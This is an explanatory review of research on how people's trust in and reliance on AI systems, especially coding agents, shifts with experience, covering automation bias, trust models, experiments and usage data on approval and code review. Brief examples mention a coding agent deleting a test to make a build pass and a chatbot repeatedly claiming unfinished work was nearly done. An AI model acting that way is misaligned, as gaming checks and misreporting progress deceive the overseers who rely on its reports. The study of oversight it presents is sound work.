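# How human trust in AI systems changes over prolonged use

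## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and how is trust measured?

Trust in an AI system is a person's expectation that the system will do what the task needs when failure would have bad consequences. This expectation matters most in an expert overseer, a person trained in the task who is responsible for checking the system's work and can reject or stop it. One example is an engineer who reviews the changes that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software largely on its own) proposes for her company's product. In her first week, she reads every line, runs the code, writes comments and sends many changes back. A year later, she skims the agent's summary, opens the two or three files she considers delicate, and approves most changes within a couple of minutes.

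A log of the engineer's approvals could look much the same whichever of four things happened in between. The agent may have improved. She may have learned where its mistakes cluster, so that by checking the right file for two minutes she now finds what used to take her an hour. She may have come to expect more of the agent than it can deliver. Or her opinion of it may have stayed the same while the number of changes waiting for her tripled.

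Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, encountered this difficulty long before coding agents existed. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

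### Trust and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The term does not apply when she has nothing to lose or does not depend on the system. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output, skipping a check or looking away. Lee and See distinguish the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Circumstances can also lead a person to rely on a system she doubts, as when an engineer with forty approvals due by the evening approves an agent's work despite her doubts.

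In a widely used 1995 definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Others equate trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See object that anyone who equates trust with behaviour will attribute to trust behaviour that was caused by workload or by the operator's confidence in her own skill. The objection is especially strong when an operator supervises a system for a year, because her workload and skill also change during that time.

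Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust, where it falls short. They also describe two properties that an average level of trust would hide. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An overseer whose trust has poor resolution trusts an agent that fails once in ten tasks about as much as one that fails once in a thousand. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An engineer whose trust has high functional specificity approves the agent's unit tests without close review but reads its database migrations line by line. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it drops the day the company replaces the underlying model, before the new one has a track record.

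### Misuse, automation bias and complacency

The common terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished misuse, or overreliance on automation, from disuse, or neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become more frequent when designers overlook how rare the condition being detected is. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers who automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest. It fits the engineer's case fairly well if nobody decided how much reviewing one person can do.

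Overreliance means accepting outputs that a reasonable check would have rejected. An overseer who accepts a faulty output has not relied too much on the system if no reasonable check would have caught the fault.

Two narrower terms describe how overreliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed with monitoring for the operator's attention. Both effects occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions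 prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. If these findings hold outside the laboratory, months of experience alone will not make an overseer immune to either effect.

Later researchers have drawn the boundary between the terms differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), tied automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, and studied both at the first failure after a run of correct operation. Parasuraman and Manzey use automation bias to cover both kinds of error. Their broader usage suits code review, where a reviewer can make both errors in one approval by accepting a faulty function the agent proposed and missing a security hole next to it that the agent didn't mention. The concept is now also used well outside aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research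 centre at Georgetown University, applies it to AI systems and lists harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

### The four outcomes of a check

An overseer can accept or reject an output, and the output can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. Suppose an agent produces 100 changes and 5 of them are wrong. One engineer accepts all 100. Her colleague rejects 10, of which 4 are wrong and 6 are right.

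| | Engineer who accepts everything | Colleague who rejects 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right change, accepted | 95 | 89 |
| Right change, rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong change, rejected | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong change, accepted | 5 | 1 |
| Agreement with the system | 100% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 93% |

The engineer who accepts everything agrees with the system more often but catches no faults. She also makes more correct decisions than her colleague, 95 against 93, because most of the changes are right. If a faulty change in production does serious damage, a manager who ranked the two by agreement or accuracy would put the wrong one first. Of the 5 faults she let through, at least 4 count as overreliance, provided her colleague's checks were reasonable. The fifth also counts if a reasonable check could have found it.

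The rejection rate alone is no better a guide, because someone who rejected 10 changes at random would have the same 10% rejection rate as the colleague and would catch half a fault on average. Distinguishing careful review from random rejection requires knowing which changes were wrong, and in software it may be months after approval before anyone knows.

### What questionnaires measure

Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the most popular one, the Jian scale, in a project for the US Air Force (*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, 1998). Respondents rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and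 "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the ratings of the distrust statements and average all twelve into one score.

The evidence supporting the scale is weaker than its popularity suggests. Expert reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) point out that its developers tested single words but built the finished scale from statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019), found that the scale's original form pushes ratings towards the positive end.

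A more basic problem is that the scale combines trust and distrust into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 online participants observe interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, in chatbot and automated-vehicle scenarios, and then fill in the scale. A model with one dimension running from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly, while one with trust and distrust as separate factors fitted acceptably. This matters when tracking an overseer over time, because a single score can hide changes in both. After a year, the engineer might rate each trust statement one point higher because the agent handles routine work well, and each distrust statement 1.4 points higher because it once deleted a test to make a build pass. These changes would cancel exactly, leaving her average score unchanged.

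In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and two universities judged the twelve-statement questionnaire more favorably. In two studies, each with 270 American participants, people read short descriptions of AI applications that performed well or badly, or that behaved with more or less integrity. Questionnaire scores closely followed those differences. The researchers also built a three-item version for repeated use, short enough to give a working overseer every week. They disagree with Scharowski and colleagues less than it appears, because their factor analysis of the performance study also produced two factors, although they still averaged the items.

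A regression model that included trust scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in participants' intention to use the applications. However, participants rated their intention on the same survey ("I would follow the system's recommendation"), so the result links one self-report to another, and nobody in the two studies had a recommendation to follow. The participants in all of these validation studies were also members of the public who read or watched something. Lee and See report a comparison by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did, so lay people's scores cannot simply be used in place of those of expert overseers.

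Even a sound trust score does not establish how much trust is desirable. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue against aiming for the maximum in *How Much Trust is Enough?* They surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition or payment by face scan and matched numerical scores to phrases from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". They treat the top phrase as a possible sign of overtrust and recommend the moderate-to-high range. However, respondents had only watched a video of two to four minutes, and the surveys did not measure either system's accuracy. The recommended range is therefore a sensible starting assumption, but the study could not show that people within it trusted the systems as much as their accuracy warranted.

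### What behaviour measures, and why it can part from trust

Behavioural measures record reliance. For the engineer they would include:

- her approval rate, the share of the agent's changes that she accepts
- her override rate, the share of decisions in which she departs from what the system recommended
- the time she spends on each change
- the number of comments she writes

In laboratory tasks, researchers also use the switch ratio, which is how often people abandon their own answer for the system's. All of these measures are easy to collect over months and do not depend on what people are willing to admit. But Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study using only such measures has not measured trust.

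Each of these measures can change while trust stays the same. Approval rates rise when the agent improves or when the team starts giving it easier tasks. Review time falls when changes get smaller or the code becomes familiar. The engineer comments less once she has put her usual complaints into the agent's standing instructions. A deadline can shift all of these measures within a day. Trust can also change without affecting behaviour, as when company policy requires the engineer to review every line regardless of what she thinks of the agent.

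Self-reports can even lead researchers to expect the opposite of what people do. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman first gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a matter for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One experiment does not establish this explanation, but the result is reason enough not to predict an overseer's vigilance from a questionnaire.

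Judging whether trust is calibrated also requires knowing how reliable the system actually is on the tasks in question, which neither kind of measure captures. Whether a trust score of 6 out of 7 or an approval rate of 97% is appropriate or reckless depends on the agent's reliability.

### When less checking is right

Falling scrutiny is therefore not an error in itself. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that a check catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that it rejects by mistake. Let *M* be the extra cost of letting a wrong output through, *F* the cost of sending a good one back, and *k* the cost of the check. Compared with accepting blindly, checking pays when

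*p · d · M > (1 − p) · f · F + k*

The colleague in the table catches 4 of 5 wrong changes and rejects 6 of 95 right ones. If each check takes her ten minutes and each needless rejection wastes thirty, checking saves time overall when a missed fault causes more than about five hours of work. If the agent improves until only 1 change in 100 is wrong, and she checks as well as before, that threshold rises to about 25 hours. She would then be right to stop reading changes to an internal dashboard, where a missed fault causes less work than that, but should still read changes to the payment system, where it causes more.

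Greater reliability does not always justify checking automation less often. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned costs to how people divided their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than the model's optimum. This result depends on one simulation and the costs its modellers assigned, but it shows why judging someone complacent requires a standard for how much monitoring the task needed. In a 2000 passage quoted in *Complacency*, a page by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, the researchers Moray and Inagaki similarly objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. An operator who checks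 as often as the task warrants will still miss some failures because they happen while she is attending to something else.

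## How does experience raise or lower trust?

An overseer's trust in a system is mostly her trust from the day before, adjusted for what the system has done since. Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated milk pasteurization plant, where an operator could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers that sometimes went wrong.

The evidence does not support the order of stages in Muir's 1994 model of trust in machines, which adapted an account of how people come to trust one another. In the model, an operator first judges a machine's predictability (whether it behaves the same way each time) and then, with more experience, its dependability (whether she can count on it). Finally, she might have faith that it will cope with situations she has never seen it face. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* recounts that Muir and Moray's own 1996 results suggested the reverse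 order. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant from their experiments and ran it with 12 students, then tried the same framework on partly automated driving. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Her experiments did confirm a simpler pattern, in which trust rose with use, fell after a fault and recovered once the machine had run without error for a while.

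Lee and Moray had already described this pattern without stages in 1992. In their time-series model, trust at each moment depended on trust at the moment before, how well the task was going and whether the automation had failed. In his dissertation that year, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee found that a fault's effect on trust spread over several trials, and that explaining what operators did required both their trust and their confidence in their own manual skill. Together with each person's standing bias, trust and self-confidence accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

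### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, reduced the running estimate to two totals. One of them, α, grows with each success a person sees, and the other, β, grows with each failure. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

*trust = α / (α + β)*

Guo and Yang treat trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 whose mean is α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight, usually a larger one, to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected beforehand. An enthusiast starts with α well above β, and someone whose mind is hard to change starts with large values of both.

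Suppose the engineer from the earlier example starts undecided about her coding agent, with α = β = 2, and counts a success as 1 and a failure as 3. After 20 successes, α is 22 and her trust is 22/24, or 0.92. One failure raises β to 5, and her trust drops to 22/27, or 0.81. To get back to 0.92 she needs α to reach 55, which takes 33 further successes. The same failure has a different effect if it comes earlier or later in an otherwise clean record:

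| Successes before the failure | Trust before | Trust after | Further successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 33 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 303 |

A long record makes trust slow to change in either direction. After 200 successes, the engineer hardly reacts to a failure. That is reasonable if the agent is unchanged, but much less so if the company has since replaced the underlying model. The tally can't account for this change because Guo and Yang assume the system's ability stays constant.

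Under that assumption trust eventually settles. If the system succeeds with probability *r*, and *s* and *f* are the weights of a success and a failure, trust tends towards

*r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)*

For an agent that is right 95% of the time and the weights above, this comes to 0.86. If we read the trust scale as a probability, someone who sees every outcome and counts failures three times as heavily as successes ends up trusting the agent less than its accuracy warrants. Long-run overtrust must have another cause, and unseen failures are an obvious candidate. If the engineer notices fewer than about a third of the failures and counts the rest as successes, her trust settles above 0.95.

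Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people, aged 24 on average, who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. Automatic alerts about the threats were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072. Guo and Yang also modified Lee and Moray's time-series model to use only the drones' record of successes and failures, and that version had an error of 0.101. For most participants, failures had a larger fitted weight than successes.

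The tally did not fit some participants, whose trust swung up and down in ways the drones' performance did not explain, or four others, who reported almost no trust from start to finish. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) again sorted people into three types, using an experiment in which 130 participants worked with an automated threat detector. An average trust curve for a team of overseers may therefore describe few of its members.

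Some evidence suggests that people's trust also reflects a running tally of past outcomes over longer periods. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* followed 53 people for several weeks as they searched images with an AI system's advice and received delayed feedback. Converting some of the model's variables into running totals of past outcomes raised the share of variation in reported trust that it could predict from about 65% to 70%. The gain is modest but consistent with people keeping such a tally.

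### Why checking can stop

Guo and Yang assume that people see the outcome of every task immediately. But a reviewer often sees an outcome only if she checks, and whether she checks depends on what she already believes. The following calculation illustrates a possible effect of this and is not a finding about real reviewers.

Take the rule from the previous section for when a check pays, and ignore the cost of sending good work back by mistake. A check is then worth making only if

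*believed error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of the check*

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches half of the errors, and a missed error wastes 200 minutes. The reviewer then expects a check to save 100 minutes times the believed error rate, which exceeds the 2 minutes spent only if they believe that more than 2% of outputs are wrong.

Suppose she starts from a uniform prior (α = β = 1 in the Beta model), so she considers every error rate between 0 and 100% equally likely, and she gives successes and failures the same weight of 1. After *n* clean checks, her estimate of the error rate is 1/(*n* + 2). It is exactly 2% after 48 clean checks and falls below 2% after 49, so she stops checking. She then adds no more successes or failures to her totals, so her estimate stays at 1 in 51 even if her run of clean checks was luck or the agent later gets worse.

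Such luck would not be rare. If the agent gets 4% of its outputs wrong, each check has a 2% chance of finding a fault, and 37% of reviewers would see 49 clean checks in a row. Each check they then skip saves them 2 minutes but loses them 4 on average. These reviewers remain too optimistic because they have stopped collecting evidence, whereas a reviewer who is too pessimistic keeps checking and corrects her view from the results.

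A more careful reviewer would keep checking for longer. If she allows for the errors her checks miss, each clean check is weaker evidence, and she needs about 99 of them instead of 49 before she stops. If she also values what she learns from each check about the thousands of outputs still to come, she will continue past 99. A customer's bug report or other outside news can also lead her to start checking again. The calculation applies to someone who weighs each output separately and hears nothing about the ones she let through.

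John Lee found part of this pattern in the pasteurization plant, where operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. They had less reason to check the automation they trusted, but this doesn't mean they stopped checking it. Determining whether reviewers of coding agents stop checking entirely requires records of their work.

### Does it matter when the errors come?

In a simple tally, the order of events does not affect the final result. Ten failures followed by ten successes give the same α and β as the reverse. A lasting effect of first impressions would therefore be evidence that people do not simply tally successes and failures.

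*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested this with a simulated classifier that named insects and other arthropods in photographs. About half of the 111 participants in the analysis had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest had little or no knowledge of it. Everyone reviewed the same 40 images, 19 labelled correctly and 21 wrongly. One group saw all the correct labels first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. Both groups rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images.

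Whether the novices saw correct labels or errors first made no significant difference. They trusted the classifier in both conditions and overestimated its accuracy, although it was wrong more often than right. Nourani and her colleagues explain that the novices lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors, which would mean they counted many failures as successes. Among people with training, those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost much of it. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly. Of the 27 in that group, 11 wrote afterwards that they had not trusted the system at all, and one noticed that it had improved but found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

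An ordinary tally of correct and incorrect labels would produce much of what Nourani and colleagues read as a lasting effect of first impressions. With the starting values and weights used above, a person who sees the 19 correct labels first has a trust of 0.78 after five images and 0.24 at the end. A person who sees the errors first goes from 0.11 to 0.24 over the same period. The greater weight of failures is enough to explain both the large fall and the small rise.

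People's beliefs after seeing all 40 images are the better test. At that point, the trained participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy differed with the order of the images, which a tally of its right and wrong labels cannot explain. On the trust questionnaire given at the same point, the effect of order just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). First impressions probably have some effect on people who can recognise errors, but this experiment supports a smaller effect than its trust curves suggest. The experiment also lasted about 20 minutes, and no participant was held responsible for a wrong label.

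In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 crowd workers search for housing in three sessions held two days apart. Each session had two searches, and in each search only one of 12 houses met all the requirements. Participants could look through the houses themselves or ask an AI system for a suggestion. The system was either always right or always wrong within a session, and the eight groups of participants covered every possible sequence across the three sessions.

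Trust rose and fell with the system's accuracy. It fell when a bad session followed a good one, and it rose from each session to the next in the group whose system was wrong in the first session and right in the other two. Among groups with two good sessions out of three, order made no significant difference to average trust. Among groups with only one, average trust was higher when the good session came first than when it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, but they averaged trust over all three sessions, and in a simple tally an early good session also raises the later ratings. With the same illustrative weights, the average would be 0.41 if the good session came first and 0.18 if it came last, although both groups would finish at 0.22.

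The house-hunters' behavior is more informative. In the group whose system was always right, the share of people who submitted its suggestion after opening it rose from 35% on the first search to 89% on the last. In the group whose system was right for two sessions and then wrong, that share dropped from 71% to 11%. After four good suggestions, these people still caught the bad ones because they could compare each suggested house with the list of requirements. Four successes are far fewer than the 49 in the calculation above, however.

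Among people who received bad advice throughout, the share who opened the system's suggestion fell from 54% at first to 29% by the last search. If the system had improved after that, most of them would not have known. Like trust, distrust can last because it leads people to stop checking whether it is still justified.

A third experiment shows that trust can recover quickly after a fault. Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, gave 171 learners an assistant that recommended study material in a format suited to each person's learning style. Some of them received a faulty recommendation, the fourth of seven. Of these, the learners who had access to explanations of how the system worked and what had gone wrong rated their trust at 83.9 the day before the fault, 73.4 on the day and 84.8 the day after. Without explanations, the ratings were 84.7, 75.8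 and 79.7. The two groups' uncertainty ranges overlap on the day after the fault, so it is not clear that the explanations sped up the recovery.

The complete recovery in the first group is hard to reconcile with a tally. To raise the group's average that far, the one success after the fault would have to weigh about 85% as much as everything the learners had counted before the fault. But that earlier total included three successes, which at the same weight would together exceed it, so no set of fixed weights fits the result. The learners may have been rating mainly the latest recommendation, or they may have treated the fault as a one-off that was little evidence about the next recommendation.

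Other theorists expect trust to lag behind the evidence. In *Human Autonomy Teaming*, Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues compare trust to hysteresis, the tendency of some materials to respond late to a force and to keep a trace of earlier ones. On that view, people who have seen the same recent performance can trust a system to different degrees, depending on what they saw before. Nourani's trained participants partly fit this description, but Zafari's learners do not, perhaps because Nourani's participants saw 21 errors in a row and Zafari's saw only one.

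### Trust and reliance over repeated sessions

Reliance can grow in a way that the usual measures miss. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies of corporate credit rating. Participants first estimated a rating, then saw an AI system's advice and decided whether to adjust their estimate. They completed 30 rounds in three sessions, with feedback on their own accuracy and the system's. Over time, the estimates they made before seeing the advice moved closer to the system's recommendations. Their accuracy improved, and they also relied more on the advice, though most final answers still fell between their own estimate and the system's. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

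Relying more on the advice was the right response here, because participants who moved further towards it made smaller errors. But the drift in first estimates makes the measures described in the previous section harder to interpret. A person who has learned to answer as the system does will rarely switch to its answer, so her low switch ratio will make her look independent. She is also more likely to share the system's mistakes, which makes her judgement a weaker check on it.

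When the researchers also showed people last year's credit score, they followed the system's advice more readily if the score was close to it and relied on their own judgement if the two conflicted. How far people follow a system therefore depends on the other information they have, as well as on their experience with it.

Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), measured trust and reliance separately in four experiments. Two varied the AI system's accuracy and the kind of explanation it gave in a repeated legal decision task, and a third placed errors early or late in such a task. In the fourth, participants planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the system's performance changed. Kahr also interviewed logistics professionals who had used a planning tool for several years.

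The two measures were related but changed differently over time. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the system too much or too little for a while after its performance had changed. Kahr also found that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors. One explanation from the tally is that a failure lowers trust less when it follows a longer record. But Kahr notes that the recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. Trust can recover when it shouldn't because the tally counts an error the same way whether it was an isolated slip or the first sign that the system has got worse.

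### Do gains in agency outweigh errors?

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) challenge this whole account most directly in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. In 2025 they studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries, interviews of about two hours at home or at work, and follow-up conversations with 12 of them. Most participants felt that the chatbots had made them better able to shape their own lives, and this feeling seemed to keep them using the systems despite errors.

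One participant, a business owner, relied on a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

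Beacock and colleagues saw an initial surge of enthusiasm for conversational AI that later errors did little to reverse. They conclude that trust models built on reliability may no longer explain how people use these systems. They object in particular to Muir's idea that trust grows in steps with good performance and is lost when the system fails.

This is a fair objection to Muir's stages, though the pasteurization experiments had already undermined them. It is a much weaker objection to the idea of a running estimate, because continued use is reliance, and a person can lower her estimate of a system and still find it worth using. The medical student seems to have had a low estimate all along, so he learned little from one more error. Another participant, a salesman, said he would accept a small chance of a wrong output as long as the consequences seemed minor. He was multiplying the error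 rate by the harm an error would do, as in the rule for when checking is worthwhile, and comparing the result with what he gained.

People who noticed errors on a task but still expected the same accuracy on it would refute the updating account. The interviews contain hints of this. The medical student, for example, said that the false figure had not made him more cautious. But the researchers did not measure what participants expected or how often they verified answers, so it is unclear whether the errors changed either. They also recruited only daily chatbot users, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error, so the study may understate the effects of errors. The researchers caution that their sample is not representative and that interviews cannot establish causes.

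The study therefore limits the account but doesn't overturn it. Experience changes what people expect of a system, but whether they keep using it also depends on what they believe it does for them. That belief can be wrong, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory.

The balance is different again for an expert overseer. Her employer usually decides whether she works with the system, so she chooses only how closely to check it. Being able to get more done may still affect that choice, because checking takes time from the other work the system lets her do. The business owner had to rebuild her own presentation, but an overseer's missed errors often harm customers or patients, whose losses she may not feel when she decides that a check is not worth two minutes.

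## Do people check AI coding agents less as they gain experience?

Two large sets of usage records show that developers approve more of a coding agent's work as they gain experience with it. One set covers approvals given while an agent was working, and the other covers reviews of code that agents had finished. Neither includes how many faults developers let through, so the records alone cannot establish whether the extra approvals were a mistake.

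### Approving actions while the agent works

The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In each turn of a session, the user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. When Anthropic studied these sessions, the default settings required the user to approve each action. The user could instead switch on full auto-approval, which let the agent act without asking.

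Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. This share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust accumulates steadily.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Newcomers who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

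For that explanation to account for the whole increase, people would have to interrupt far more often under auto-approval than under manual approval. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether auto-approval was on, and that auto-approved sessions made up 20% of newcomers' turns and 40% of experienced users' turns. Overall rates of 5% and 9% would then mean that people interrupted about 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approval. The gap could be that wide, but experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

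An interruption is also a loose measure of checking. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%, the largest group. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Those turns may include some that users watched closely and some that they didn't watch at all.

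### How often does the agent ask?

Users would have good reason to watch less if the agent reliably stopped when it was unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for asking was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

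An independent dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to log their work. Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code it wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent stopped far less often than Anthropic had reported. The two teams may have counted different things, since the *SWE-chat* figure seems to cover only the agent's use of a built-in question tool, while Anthropic relied on Claude's reading of the sessions.

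The interruption rate in *SWE-chat* stayed stable over the period of the data, while Anthropic found a rise from 5% to 9%. The two results are compatible because Baumann and colleagues tracked the rate over calendar time, and Anthropic tracked it by how many sessions each user had completed. New users join every month, which can keep the average steady even as individual users change. Users in *SWE-chat* also checked the agent in ways that interruption counts don't include. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

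### Who reaches 750 sessions?

Anthropic published its study on 18 February 2026, 152 days after the sign-up cut-off. A user who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and is therefore unlikely to be typical of new users.

This selection could produce the whole rise in auto-approval even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 20% of newcomers always use auto-approval and the rest never do. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, perhaps because constant prompts drive the others away, they will make up 40% of the people who get there. Selection and changing habits probably both contribute, but Anthropic's curve groups sessions by tenure instead of following a fixed set of people, so it can't separate the two effects.

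Manual approval is also the default, so, as Anthropic notes, the auto-approval rate can only rise as people discover the option and configure the product to their liking. A user who disliked the approval prompts from the first day but took three weeks to find the setting would look like someone whose trust had grown.

A repeat of the study today would face a different problem, because on some plans a session without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to give it up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans have run in "auto mode" since 14 August 2026 unless the user had set another default. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user.

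Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the agent and uses the findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. Privacy constraints kept its researchers from reading the underlying sessions, so they relied on Claude's classifications, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. Anthropic lists many of these limits itself. Its counts of auto-approval are probably reliable, but its interpretation of them as growing trust is less certain.

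One of Anthropic's supporting arguments has since weakened. The longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggested that better models were not the only cause and that users' growing trust also contributed. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses usage data from other companies, found a sudden jump with a new model. The longest turns held at around 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, then spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption of its successor, Opus 4.7, before settling near 90. Jellyfish has no data on how experienced each user was, but its figures suggest that a new model can abruptly change how long the longest turns last.

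Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend from its customers. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. If Claude's judgments were correct, the staff had good reason to step in less. However, these figures compare months, so they reflect both the staff's growing experience and improvements in the agent. They also count interventions per session, whereas the customer figures count interruptions per turn.

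### Reviewing finished code

A developer who auto-approves an agent's actions may still check the result later, for example by letting the agent run for an hour and then reading every line it wrote. On the code-hosting site GitHub, this later check takes place in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can comment on, send back or approve before someone merges it into the project.

AIDev is the largest public collection of such proposals from agents. It holds 932,791 pull requests from five agents across 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev's records of human reviews in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). They selected the 400 people who had reviewed agent pull requests at least ten times. These people wrote 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025, with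 a median of 17 each.

Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Across all reviewers, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%. Because the same people appear in both halves, the overall rise cannot come from cautious reviewers dropping out, as it could in Anthropic's data.

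The change is larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half.

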